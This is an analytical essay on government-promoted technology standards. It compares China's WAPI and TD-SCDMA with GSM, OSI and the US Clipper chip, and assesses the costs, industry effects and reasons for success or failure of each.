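The government had already begun using its own purchasing to support WAPI. In December 2005 three ministries ordered public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. WTO rules did not prevent this because China had not joined the agreement on government procurement. In March 2006, 22 Chinese companies and institutions, including the four big telecom operators, formed an alliance to promote WAPI. China also dropped the rule that only domestic firms could obtain licences. *A New WAPI* cites a Chinese press report that the American chip maker Conexant had applied to join the alliance, but Gao found that the leading foreign firms stayed away.

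China submitted WAPI to ISO again in October 2009, this time as an alternative to be offered alongside the existing security mechanism, and cited research on "loopholes" in Wi-Fi. IEEE 802 replied that the cited papers dealt with WEP and the 2003 stopgap, and that there was no known attack on the mandatory parts of the newer security. By then, more than a billion 802.11 devices were in use. According to the Linux Wireless wiki, which Linux developers maintain, a majority voted for the proposal in January 2010, over American and British opposition. That vote only started work on a document, and ISO has continued to adopt the IEEE's versions of 802.11. *Proposed Resolution of CN Comments* (Harkins, 2022) reports that members approved the 2020 edition in a ballot, with comments from China's national body. The official who convened the ISO working group at the time of the ballot had an email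 address at IWNCOMM.

WAPI reached ordinary buyers through phones. From about 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to the iPhone it sold in China in 2010, but users could ignore it. The Linux developers found little evidence of WAPI in use anywhere "except sometimes in China", and even there it was not used exclusively. They concluded that Linux should support WAPI so that manufacturers could sell where China required it, but only as an option that users could turn off.

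Network equipment shows the same pattern. Huawei's product manual section *Understanding WLAN Security Policies* lists WAPI as one choice beside WEP and three generations of WPA. The WAPI industry alliance (WAPIA) still updates the technology, and its *Guides to Wireless Local Area Network Product Engineering Implementation* (2025) covers WAPI's use with 802.11be, the IEEE standard behind Wi-Fi 7. *无线局域网密码应用基本要求* (2024), a standard from the Beijing association ZSA, sets requirements for encryption in organisations' wireless networks. It cites the WAPI standards, still with the GB prefix of mandatory standards, although the government postponed compulsory certification in 2004. These documents are evidence that vendors and some institutions maintain WAPI, but they don't show how many connections use it.

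SMS4, the cipher in China's wireless standard, was more successful than the standard itself. China renamed it SM4 and published a standard for it in 2012. The best attacks listed in Wikipedia's *SM4 (cipher)* break a version reduced to 22 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. In 2021, ISO added SM4 to its standard for block ciphers. The same year, engineers published a specification for using it in TLS 1.3, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The specification carries a notice that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, does not endorse that use.

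A public cipher is easy to accept because a standard can add it to a list of options without affecting the others, whereas WAPI would have changed the rules for every device. Chaplin and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that 802.11i already let a country add its own cipher and authentication method without the IEEE's permission and without cutting off foreign equipment. China could have used SMS4 in Wi-Fi from the start, but it would have given up control over the rest of the design.

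### Which explanation fits

Secrecy and forced partnership are the easiest causes to test, because China removed both in early 2006 and firms still did not switch. But an open WAPI might have attracted foreign manufacturers in 2003 and 2004, when Wi-Fi's security flaws had no lasting fix. By the time China opened WAPI, buyers were putting about 250,000 new devices with a lasting fix, 802.11i, into use every day, by the IEEE's estimate. The restrictions lost WAPI possible allies when it most needed them, and probably votes in the ballot.

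Trade pressure explains why the mandate ended in April 2004, but it is less convincing as the reason WAPI failed, since the government would have faced a product shortage in June anyway. Zhou adds that the pressure worked partly because support inside China was weak. The ministry's own departments disagreed about WAPI, and the powerful economic planning agency did not fund it, so the government could easily trade it away.

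The best-supported explanation is that China's supply chain depended on foreign firms. IWNCOMM had about 100 employees and could not make chips. Its design partner had about 80 employees and little experience with core chips. Several Taiwanese firms tried to help but also failed to deliver. Intel, Broadcom and Texas Instruments could have made the chips but refused, so a ban on Wi-Fi would have left Chinese laptop makers without parts.

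This problem was closely tied to Wi-Fi's installed base. Huawei had been one of the first firms with rights to WAPI, but Zhou's interviewees said that neither it nor ZTE took the standard seriously, because customers already wanted Wi-Fi. The mobile operators were also building their wireless services on Wi-Fi. The firms that WAPI was supposed to help therefore had good commercial reasons not to pursue it.

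The case of phones supports this reading. Once chips could handle both systems and the cipher was public, manufacturers complied with a rule that required them to add WAPI but let them keep Wi-Fi. The state could get its standard into products only by allowing Wi-Fi to remain.

Gao and Zhou wrote before that happened and relied heavily on sources in Chinese industry and government, so their accounts of what foreign firms wanted are less reliable than their accounts of divisions within China. Zhou's comparison with TD-SCDMA, China's 3G standard, is still useful. Foreign equipment makers helped develop TD-SCDMA, if sometimes reluctantly, and it went much further than WAPI.

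## What did China gain and lose from its own 3G standard?

China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator, built a national network on TD-SCDMA, China's 3G standard, and had more than 190 million users on it by the end of 2013. But the network was very expensive, operators abroad hardly used the standard, and China issued licences for its 4G successor less than five years after the 3G licences. Whether the effort was worthwhile depends mainly on how much it helped Chinese industry and the 4G technology that followed.

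### One band instead of two

W-CDMA, the 3G standard of Europe and Japan, and CDMA2000, the American one, use paired bands, so a phone sends on one frequency and receives on another. China's TD-SCDMA uses a single band, on which the phone and the base station take turns quickly enough to seem to send at the same time. *A Comprehensive Survey of TDD-Based Mobile Communication Systems* (Chen and Sun, 2015) describes a five-millisecond cycle with seven ordinary time slots and a short special one for switching between sending and receiving. If customers download far more than they upload, the operator can give five slots to downloading and two to uploading.

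Because the phone and the base station transmit on the same frequency, the base station can work out from a phone's signal how best to aim its own transmissions back. The operator also doesn't need two matching bands, which are increasingly scarce. But neighbouring base stations must synchronise their clocks, or one will transmit while another is trying to pick up a distant phone. Data is also sometimes delayed until the next time slot for its direction, and the range is usually shorter. Chen and Sun, who worked for Datang, the state-owned company behind TD-SCDMA, think good engineering can deal with most of these problems.

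### From Beijing to the ITU

China bought its 2G technology from abroad, choosing GSM, the European standard. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014) explains why depending on foreign standards worried officials. Japanese phone makers, which had played no part in designing GSM, had to pay its patent holders 6–10% of the price of each phone and struggled to keep up with changes to the specifications. In China, protective rules raised domestic brands' share of the phone market from zero in 1998 to 55% in 2003, but it soon fell below half. According to Marukawa, the ministry in charge concluded that it needed to control the core technology. The TD-SCDMA project had already begun by then, but this conclusion may help explain why the government persisted with it.

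TD-SCDMA grew out of SCDMA, an earlier Chinese system that a state research academy developed with a company set up by two Chinese people working in the United States. *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009) reports that when the ITU asked for 3G proposals in April 1997, China at first only registered a team to evaluate them. The academy submitted TD-SCDMA on the deadline in June 1998, with the signatures of a minister and two vice-ministers. The other fifteen proposals all came from developed countries.

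Datang's main partner was Siemens, which backed TD-SCDMA because Europe had dropped Siemens's own time-division design in favour of W-CDMA. Whalley and colleagues put Siemens's spending on TD-SCDMA at $70 million between 1998 and 2003, while Kshetri, Palvia and Dai (2011), in *Chinese institutions and standardization*, give $1 billion by early 2001. The lower figure came from a Siemens manager and is probably more accurate. The partnership broke up in 2003, when Datang insisted on switching to a different version of the technology, and Siemens formed a joint venture with Huawei instead.

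The ITU had hoped for a single world standard for 3G, but the camps behind W-CDMA and CDMA2000 would not compromise, so in May 2000 it approved five standards, including TD-SCDMA. Acceptance was much easier for TD-SCDMA than for WAPI because nobody had to give up a rival standard to make room for it. 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that writes most mobile specifications, also accepted TD-SCDMA in March 2001.

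### How the state promoted it

Whalley and colleagues report that few manufacturers or operators apart from Datang were interested in the Chinese standard at first, even after it won international approval. Huawei and ZTE had invested in the two foreign standards and were doing no research on the Chinese one.

In October 2002 the Ministry of Information Industry tried to change expectations by reserving 155 MHz of radio spectrum for TD-SCDMA and 60 MHz for each of its rivals. (Marukawa gives the rivals 180 MHz between them, which would still favour TD-SCDMA.) About two-thirds of the Chinese standard's share was in a band that it did not yet use, but the ministry's support was clear. The next day Siemens announced another €50 million of investment, and before the end of the month eight Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, formed an alliance to develop the standard.

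Marukawa describes a fund of 700 million yuan that went to the alliance's members, who paid it to Datang as licence fees, so the state was in effect financing Datang through its customers. Datang's mobile subsidiary spent about 400 million yuan a year and earned about half that. Special funds and official loans filled the gap, and in 2007 the China Development Bank lent it 4.6 billion yuan for fifteen years without interest.

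The ministry also would not let Chinese operators offer either foreign standard until TD-SCDMA was ready, although NTT DoCoMo had launched W-CDMA in Japan in October 2001. In laboratory tests in 2005, TD-SCDMA phones performed badly because of poor chips, and equipment from different makers did not work together as well as engineers had hoped. Later tests went better. In April 2008 China Mobile began a trial service in eight cities, with an initial order of only 60,000 phones.

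China finally issued its 3G licences in January 2009, giving TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, W-CDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile had wanted W-CDMA, which shares its core network with GSM and would have made it easier for customers to use their phones abroad. In 2011 Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, quoted an analyst who said that China Mobile "had no choice". The government apparently thought that only the largest operator could make the standard succeed. It gave the two smaller operators mature technology, perhaps because it doubted that even China Mobile could.

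### Slow growth at home, almost none abroad

China Mobile had a head start of about a year and wasted most of it. By mid-2009 it had signed up around a million TD-SCDMA customers in fourteen months, according to the trade news site Fierce Network. It cut its target for the year from ten million to three million, and the ministry halved its own three-year target from 100 million to 50 million. China Mobile set aside 10 billion yuan that year to subsidise devices, but few were available. Motorola had launched one TD-SCDMA phone, and Nokia and Sony Ericsson had not committed to making any. The network covered 38 cities, while China Telecom's covered 342.

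China Mobile's 3G network had few users, so few phones were made for it, and the lack of phones kept users away. In 2011, Knowledge at Wharton counted about 60 smartphone models for China Mobile's network, 100 for China Telecom's and 200 for China Unicom's. China Mobile's network was also slow, and Credit Suisse found that China Unicom's 3G was four to six times faster in the early afternoon.

Marukawa collected subscriber numbers, in millions, from the operators' websites. The last column is China Mobile's share of all 3G subscribers in China.

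| End of year | China Mobile (TD-SCDMA) | China Unicom (W-CDMA) | China Telecom (CDMA2000) | China Mobile's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 2010 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 44% |
| 2011 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 40% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 38% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 122.6 | 103.1 | 46% |

If the ministry's three-year period began when the licences were issued, TD-SCDMA only just met the reduced target and reached half the original one. It had more subscribers than its rivals from 2010, but its operator, China Mobile, had more than 70% of 2G subscribers. By the end of 2012 only 12% of China Mobile's customers had moved to 3G, against 32% at China Unicom and 43% at China Telecom. The early totals may also overstate its 3G success. One analyst told Knowledge at Wharton that about 40% of China Mobile's 3G customers in 2011 were using the network as a cheap replacement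 for a fixed line. Without them it would have had about 16 million 3G customers instead of 27 million, no more than China Telecom.

The number of subscribers then doubled in 2013. Marukawa thinks China Mobile's plans for 4G and the iPhone's arrival on its networks may have helped, though neither was an achievement of TD-SCDMA itself.

TD-SCDMA was used very little outside China. Datang, ZTE and Samsung built a $58 million trial network in South Korea in 2007, and the Chinese manufacturer Potevio built a small commercial network in Italy with a local firm in 2008. Neither led to wide use, and Chen and Sun list China as the only place where operators deployed the standard. At the end of 2011, TD-SCDMA had 0.9% of the world's mobile subscribers, while W-CDMA had 16%.

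### What it cost

*China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (Caixin, 2014) cited a Nomura Securities estimate that spending on network construction would probably exceed 188 billion yuan by the end of that year. Marketing and phone promotions brought the total to about 200 billion yuan, or some $32 billion at the time.

Not all of this spending was waste, because China Mobile would have had to build some 3G network anyway, and W-CDMA equipment also cost money. The spending works out at about 1,000 yuan for each of roughly 200 million users. The loss is the difference between what China Mobile spent and what a W-CDMA network of similar size would have cost, plus the business it lost through poor service. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of either. Some of the spending was avoidable. According to Fierce Network, equipment that China Mobile installed in 2007 could not be upgraded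 to 4G, and the company asked its suppliers to replace it.

It is also hard to say how much the delay hurt China. China started 3G more than seven years after Japan, and in 2011 only 7% of its mobile subscribers used it, compared with about 40% in the United States. But early 3G did poorly in Europe. Operators paid $46 billion for licences in Germany alone, and several European operators gave theirs back before the market began to grow in the second half of 2006. Judging by Europe, China may have missed only two or three useful years of 3G. Whalley and colleagues add that the government was also waiting to reorganise its telecom companies, so TD-SCDMA does not account for the whole delay.

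Little of the dispute concerns the standard's effect on competition among China's carriers. China Unicom and China Telecom together had 28% of the country's 2G subscribers at the end of 2009, but 54% of its 3G subscribers by the end of 2013. Making China Mobile, the dominant operator, use the weakest standard gave its customers worse service and its competitors a chance to gain market share, whether or not anybody intended this.

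### Did it lower royalties?

Defenders of the policy say that a domestic standard gives China bargaining power even if few people use it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (2013), which summarises research by Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree, supports this view. It concludes that foreign patent holders cut their rates in advance to stop Chinese alternatives from gaining ground. The commission, which advises the US Congress, regards this as a cost to American firms. Breznitz's *Technology Standards in China* concludes that China's exclusionary standards were neither commercially successful nor fully exclusionary. Both findings can be true, since a patent holder might lower its price in case a rival standard succeeds.

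The royalties charged by Qualcomm, which held many of the key 3G patents, provide a rough test. *NDRC and Qualcomm Reach Resolution of Antimonopoly Law Complaint* (China IPR, 2015) lists the new terms from Qualcomm's February 2015 settlement of an antitrust case with China's economic planning agency. Qualcomm would charge 5% for 3G phones, including those that also supported 4G, and 3.5% for 4G phones that supported neither W-CDMA nor CDMA. Both rates would apply to only 65% of the phone's price.

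On a phone that sells for 1,000 yuan, a 5% royalty on the full price would be 50 yuan. The smaller base reduces it to 32.50 yuan, and leaving out the two foreign 3G standards reduces it to 22.75 yuan. The first saving, of 17.50 yuan, came from the regulator. Cleary Gottlieb's *China's NDRC Concludes Qualcomm Investigation, Imposes Changes in Licensing Practices*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the decision shrank the base without ordering lower percentages. TD-SCDMA deserves some credit for the second saving, of 9.75 yuan, because it let a phone have a 3G mode and still qualify for the 4G rate. However, many buyers wanted a phone that also worked on other operators' networks, and the rate for such a phone was 5%.

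TD-SCDMA probably saved Chinese phone makers some money, but much less than its supporters hoped in 2000. Foreign companies also held some of its patents. Whalley and colleagues cite estimates of the Chinese share that range from 7% to more than half, and they found no settled arrangement for licensing the patents.

### Did it build an industry?

When China made its proposal to the ITU, Huawei and ZTE mostly made telephone exchanges and had little experience with wireless equipment. Nine years later, ZTE won about 45% of the work in the tender for China Mobile's trial network, and Datang won about 27%. The joint venture between Siemens and Huawei won most of the rest. Chinese firms would probably not have done so well in an open contest for a W-CDMA network at that time.

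But this shows that Chinese firms could sell in a protected market, not that TD-SCDMA made them competitive. ZTE and Huawei developed equipment for all three standards and sold to operators around the world that had never considered TD-SCDMA. Datang, which depended most on TD-SCDMA, also depended most on official loans. Xudong Gao (2014), in *A latecomer's strategy to promote a technology standard*, found that innovation was far from enough for Datang, which also had to become good at winning support from government and scholars. Those skills are of limited help in selling base stations outside China.

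The record in chips is mixed. Commit, a venture of Potevio, Nokia, Texas Instruments, LG and others, went bankrupt in 2008. Spreadtrum did much better. In 2004 it made the first single chip to support both TD-SCDMA and GSM, and in 2007 it listed on NASDAQ. But it already had a GSM chip on the market, and by 2006, when TD-SCDMA had no paying customers, it had about a tenth of China's GSM chip sales. The Chinese standard gave Spreadtrum an extra product, and perhaps a privileged one, but GSM supported its early growth.

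### Would TD-LTE have come anyway?

The strongest claim for TD-SCDMA is that it led to TD-LTE, which operators outside China did adopt. TD-LTE is the version of LTE, the main 4G standard, that uses single bands instead of paired ones. Two sources with opposite interests have examined how much of TD-LTE came from TD-SCDMA, and they agree about more than one might expect. Signals Research Group's *The LTE Standard* (2014), which Ericsson and Qualcomm commissioned, argues that LTE was a joint effort in which no country dominated. Chen and Sun worked for the company that would get the credit if TD-LTE was a Chinese invention.

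Both describe TD-LTE as a new design. TD-SCDMA separated users by giving their signals different codes, while LTE divides the band into many narrow channels and shares them among users. Chen and Sun write that TD-LTE is not backward compatible with 3G, so a TD-SCDMA phone cannot use it.

Time-division LTE mainly inherited TD-SCDMA's pattern of alternating between sending and receiving, and even that changed. Until 2007, 3GPP was working on two time-division designs for LTE, one of which used time slots of 0.675 milliseconds so that operators could move smoothly from TD-SCDMA. In September 2007 China Mobile, Vodafone and Verizon Wireless proposed keeping only one design, and Datang's parent academy, Huawei and ZTE backed the plan. China Mobile, the country's largest operator, wanted to drop TD-SCDMA's timing because a design closer to everybody else's had a better chance abroad. The result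 used units of one millisecond, the same as in paired LTE, so one chip design could serve both versions. It kept TD-SCDMA's five-millisecond half-frame and its special slot for switching between sending and receiving.

Signals Research Group also sorted almost 43,000 documents that companies submitted during LTE's development. More than four-fifths made no distinction between paired and single bands. Of those that dealt only with single bands, 19% came from China, 28% from Europe and 23% from the United States. China's share was higher here than in the rest of LTE, where it was about an eighth. These shares suggest that no one country wrote the standard, though a count of documents is a poor measure of which ones mattered.

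A single-band version of 4G would almost certainly have existed without TD-SCDMA. The first requirements for LTE, in 2005, already included it. European operators had bought single-band spectrum for 3G and had done very little with it. The European 3G standard had its own time-division mode, which had much in common with TD-SCDMA, according to a 3GPP technical paper. WiMAX, a rival wireless technology backed by Intel, also mostly used single bands, and many of its operators later moved to TD-LTE.

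Without TD-SCDMA, TD-LTE might not have had such a large early customer as China Mobile. The company received its 4G licence in December 2013, and a year later it had 700,000 TD-LTE base stations and 80 million subscribers, many times what TD-SCDMA had managed in its first year. Manufacturers could count on huge orders, which must have helped operators elsewhere. By the end of 2014 there were 44 commercial TD-LTE networks, including Sprint's in the United States and SoftBank's in Japan. China Mobile was in a hurry partly because its 3G network was so poor. Duncan Clark, a telecoms consultant in Beijing, said in 2011 that it wanted to get out of TD-SCDMA "as soon as possible". China Telecom and China Unicom, which had the foreign 3G standards, preferred the paired version of LTE. China Mobile might well have made the same choice if it had received a W-CDMA licence.

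If that is right, TD-SCDMA helped TD-LTE mostly by giving China Mobile a reason to want it. The benefit was real, but China could have obtained it for less by assigning single-band 4G spectrum to China Mobile without first making it build a 3G network that few people wanted.

The case that TD-SCDMA had a longer legacy is weaker still. Chen and Sun predicted in 2015 that time division would matter more in 5G, and most mid-band 5G networks do use it. They use it because large blocks of spectrum are easier to find unpaired than paired, and because it suits big antenna arrays. Both reasons would have applied whatever China had done in 3G. Engineers who built such antennas for TD-SCDMA did gain early experience, which may have helped Datang and its partners.

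### Phones that support several standards

Marukawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, thinks China was fighting for a standard that was losing its value. In his account, when network effects exist, the intensity of a standards war depends on switching costs multiplied by the expected size of the market. In the first generation, switching meant buying another phone and changing one's number, but the market was small, peaking at 102 million subscribers, so competition was moderate. In the second generation, switching costs were still high and the market grew to billions. GSM won most of it, and Japanese phone makers, whose standard no foreign operator adopted, became marginal.

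Then chips improved, and manufacturers could put several standards in one phone without making it much heavier or more expensive. The phone could move between networks without its owner noticing, so customers of a losing standard no longer lost much. Phones for China Mobile's 4G network supported five standards: TD-LTE, paired LTE, TD-SCDMA, W-CDMA and GSM. Apple had played no part in developing the mobile standards, yet it did far better in smartphones than Nokia, which had always been central to that work. Marukawa concluded that favouring TD-LTE would do little to help Chinese industry or to harm industry elsewhere.

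Marukawa's theory does not fit 3G very well, since the contest was fierce even though switching had become easy. He explains that chips improved faster than the parties expected. This is plausible, but it means that one of only four cases needs a special explanation. He is also too quick to conclude that patent holders cannot charge much when users can switch easily. A phone that supports five standards uses the patents in all five. Under its 2015 terms, Qualcomm charged more for phones with the foreign 3G standards than for phones without them, so easy switching helped users more than it helped phone makers.

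In 2011 an analyst told Knowledge at Wharton that Apple was "very unlikely" to make a TD-SCDMA iPhone. Within about three years China Mobile was selling one, because the chips had made it easy to add the Chinese standard. Apple did not have to drop any other standard to do this, so adding TD-SCDMA to the iPhone took no users away from W-CDMA.

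## When have Western governments managed to impose or promote a standard?

Governments can promote standards successfully. GSM, Europe's digital mobile phone standard, had official backing and spread across the world, unlike WAPI and TD-SCDMA. But two other Western campaigns failed. In the 1980s, governments on both sides of the Atlantic backed the OSI network standards, which lost to the protocols that now run the internet. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption standard that would have let investigators decode messages, and few people wanted it.

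### GSM: operators that promised to buy

In 1982 national monopolies ran Europe's telephone networks, and Haug's *The Road To GSM* (2007) describes the mobile market as very fragmented. Selian's *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union, explains that each country developed its own system, so manufacturers made equipment that worked only within one country's borders. In 1982 Europe's postal and telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design one digital system for the continent. Haug chaired it for ten years.

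The committee agreed that callers should share a radio channel by taking turns in short time slots. But France and Germany wanted wide channels, in which their manufacturers Alcatel and SEL had invested, while the Nordic countries wanted narrow ones, in which their manufacturers Ericsson and Nokia had invested. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, only France and Germany still supported wide channels, but they could block a decision because the committee needed unanimity.

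According to *All agreed*, a chapter of Ericsson's company history, France was the last to give way. At a seminar in Brussels that April, an Alcatel executive realised that the others would go ahead without the company. The committee then accepted one or two French changes to the design to let France save face. Ericsson was on the winning side, so its account may understate these changes. Ministers signed the agreement in Bonn in May.

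A specification does not oblige anybody to buy anything, so Stephen Temple, a British official, led the work on a second agreement, the GSM Memorandum of Understanding. The operators that signed it promised to build their next networks to the common standard and to have them on air in 1991. According to 3GPP's *GSM UMTS milestones* (2007), 15 operators from 13 countries signed it in September 1987.

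Suppose a phone costs €50 million to design and each country's operator expects to sell 100,000 of them. A manufacturer serving one country has to recover €500 of design costs on every phone. If thirteen countries buy the same phone at the same time, this falls to about €38. No operator could get the lower cost alone, and an operator that moved early would pay far more than those that waited. The agreement removed the reason to wait, and the operators placed ten contracts for network equipment in the autumn of 1988, about two years before the committee froze the first full set of specifications.

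In *A spectrum of generations games*, a profile in the engineering magazine Ingenia, Temple said that the operators had taken the risk out of the technology for one another. He was describing his own invention, but he has also credited other causes. *GSM MOU* (Temple, 2007) lists competition among suppliers, handset subsidies and pressure on manufacturers from Mannesmann, a German operator that pushed them to supply phones because it "had no other choice".

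The governments' main contribution was radio spectrum. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 25 June 1987 on the frequency bands* (1987) required member states to reserve two 9 MHz blocks exclusively for a pan-European digital service by January 1991, and to plan for its expansion into a wider band. Governments then awarded licences by comparing the applicants' plans.

The European Union in effect mandated GSM, although its directives reserved frequencies without linking them to a specific technology (European Commission, 1998). The 1987 directive defined the service that would use them as one that every member state would provide to a common specification, with access for users from all the other member states. GSM was the only system in development that would meet this definition, so an operator that wanted the frequencies had no other system to build.

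The operators were late. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* dates the first commercial service, in Finland, to January 1992. By the end of that year GSM networks were operating in only seven areas, so at least six of the thirteen countries missed the date by a year or more. Truly portable phones arrived in 1993. But no other digital system was ready in the meantime, and by the end of 1994 there were 69 GSM networks in 43 areas.

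GSM then spread beyond the reach of European law. GSMA's *Our history*, the industry association's own timeline, records that in 1993 Australia's Telstra became the first operator outside Europe to sign the agreement. Selian reports that in December 2000 GSM had 440 million of the world's 637 million digital subscribers, or 69%. In 1999, it had 88% of all mobile subscribers in Africa, almost the same share as in Europe, but only 4% in North America.

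Nobody had planned for GSM to become so popular, and according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*, even the committee's members were surprised. Selian attributes much of its popularity to roaming, which let customers use the same phone in many countries. Europe was also lucky that its main competitor, the United States, was slow to move to digital mobile phones. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) explains that this was because the American wired network was cheap and reliable. Selian adds that European countries happened to open their telephone markets to competition just as GSM became available, which greatly increased demand.

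A single standard also had drawbacks. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, argue that companies invest less in research when they all share one standard, because each can benefit from the others' improvements. The United States let operators choose their own standards, and in the mid-1990s Qualcomm introduced CDMA, which separates callers by code instead of by time slot. Selian puts its capacity at more than three times that of time-slot systems. Europe later adopted the same principle for W-CDMA. If the United States had imposed a single standard in the late 1980s, CDMA might not have reached customers when it did.

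*Entry, standards and competition* (2005), a statistical comparison of countries, partly supports both sides. Digital mobile service arrived earlier and spread faster in countries with a single standard, but operators that shared a standard competed less aggressively on price.

### OSI: agencies that had to buy

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a family of standards for connecting computers from different manufacturers. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces it to a proposal that the British computer industry made to ISO in 1977. Its supporters wanted an alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the state telephone monopolies. General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of machines that could not exchange data, became one of OSI's leading advocates.

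OSI divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that different committees could work on different layers. Anyone with an interest could take part. According to one American participant, IBM's delegates skilfully steered the talks to suit the company's business. Telephone engineers wanted a computer to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while many computer scientists wanted each packet of data to travel independently. The committees could not agree, so they included both designs, which made the standards larger and more complex.

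Governments supported OSI anyway. The European Economic Community invested heavily in it, and in 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually to OSI from TCP/IP, whose development the department had funded. In August 1988 the US Commerce Department issued a purchasing rule that covered email and file transfer. The second version of the rule, *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), from the department's standards agency, NIST, states that federal agencies had been required since 15 August 1990 to specify OSI protocols in contracts for network products. The 1991 version also added remote access to another computer.

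GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products but did not stop them from buying or using others. The 1991 text allowed them to purchase other protocols "for the indefinite future", and an agency's head could waive the requirement if compliance would harm the agency's work or cost too much. The same text, issued eight months after the requirement took effect, stated that products "are or soon will be available from major vendors".

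TCP/IP was already working. The Defense Department had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix, and anybody could implement it for free. But a company that wanted to build OSI products had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO. Russell quotes a former IBM engineer in France who called OSI more complete and more elaborate, "but it is expensive".

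TCP/IP also had users. *Untold Internet* (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015) lists three American networks that had adopted it by 1987, including two that the National Science Foundation funded. Noel Chiappa, an internet engineer, thinks Russell's account concentrates too much on committees, and in *OSI* (2013) he calls TCP/IP's lead in users "really a Big Deal". Both explanations are probably right, because the committees' delays gave TCP/IP time to build its lead.

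In 1989 Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI, gave a talk in Europe titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. In September 1994 NIST proposed dropping the American OSI requirement. On 15 May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement, which had been in force for less than five years, and let agencies choose internet standards instead.

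During that time an agency could comply by buying OSI products and still send all its messages over TCP/IP. So the rule, like the penalty in the hotel example, encouraged support for both standards.

TCP/IP had a government mandate too, so this was not a contest between government and the market. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, ARPANET, so every contractor that wanted to stay connected had to adopt TCP/IP. The mandate succeeded, and ARPA controlled the network, had working software to offer and imposed the change on a small group that depended on its money. The Commerce Department, by contrast, was asking every federal agency to buy products that were often unfinished, when many of the people those agencies wanted to reach used something else.

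### The Clipper chip: access that buyers did not want

In the early 1990s Americans could encrypt their conversations as strongly as they liked, but companies needed a State Department licence to export encryption because the law treated it as a munition. Matt Blaze, a young researcher in AT&T's laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T announced a device in 1992 that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a substitute.

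The government announced the substitute, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. The chip offered a strong cipher in products that companies could export freely, and in return the government would hold a key to every chip, an arrangement called key escrow.

When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a session key for the call, and each chip sent the other a 128-bit block. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the chip's own permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that let the receiving chip detect a false block. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key that all the chips shared. Two government agencies each held one part of every chip's permanent key.

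An investigator with a wiretap would record the call, decrypt the block, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key. The investigator needed both parts to decrypt the session key and then the call, so neither agency could listen in alone.

Blaze found a way around this in 1994. A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid block, but it could check only the block's 16-bit checksum because it did not know the other chip's permanent key. The checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which would take a little under an hour on average at twenty tries a second. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, and the block would be useless to an investigator.

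The New York Times (1994) reported the finding on its front page in June. The flaw let people use the government's cipher without giving the government access, which defeated the purpose of the chip, but it did not let outsiders listen to calls. NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective and that the technology was strictly voluntary for the private sector. Industry executives doubted that it would stay voluntary and told the newspaper that a federal standard could be the first step towards a requirement for private companies or exported devices.

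AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. The government had persuaded it to replace the cipher in its original device with the chip by agreeing to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Officials tried to revive key escrow under other names, but by the end of the 1990s they had given up and relaxed the export rules on encryption.

Blaze does not think the flaw caused Clipper to fail. Critics had objected from the start that criminals would avoid a system the government could decrypt, that a database of users' keys would attract spies, and that nobody should trust a secret cipher from the NSA. Blaze also argues that buyers would have rejected the chip on cost alone, because software was making encryption almost free.

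This makes it harder to blame distrust for Clipper's failure, but the cost came largely from building in government access. Clipper needed tamper-resistant hardware to keep its cipher secret and to force phones to send the block. Ordinary encryption software needed neither a secret cipher nor the block. Blaze opposed Clipper and was looking back after his side had won, but the lack of other manufacturers is good evidence that companies expected little demand.

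China could later answer similar distrust of WAPI by publishing the standard's cipher. The NSA published the Clipper chip's cipher in 1998, but this could not have saved the chip, because its purpose was to give the government access to encrypted communications.

### American, European and Chinese approaches

The United States generally leaves standards to companies and private bodies. NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016) cites a 1995 law that directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. The European Union sets legal requirements, for instance on product safety, and since 1985 has left the technical details to three European standards organisations in which industry takes part. China's system grew out of a planned economy in which government committees wrote the standards. It now lets groups of companies publish their own,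 but the state still sets the priorities. None of the three follows its model strictly. The United States, for example, departed from its model with GOSIP and Clipper. All three governments have taken a more active role in recent years.

### What GSM had that the others lacked

| | GSM | OSI | Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments did | Reserved spectrum, awarded licences and encouraged operators to commit together | Required agencies to specify it in contracts, from 1990 in the United States | Offered easier exports and bought devices |
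| Who already used a rival | Customers of separate national analogue networks | Universities, researchers and the US military, on TCP/IP | Users of ordinary encryption |
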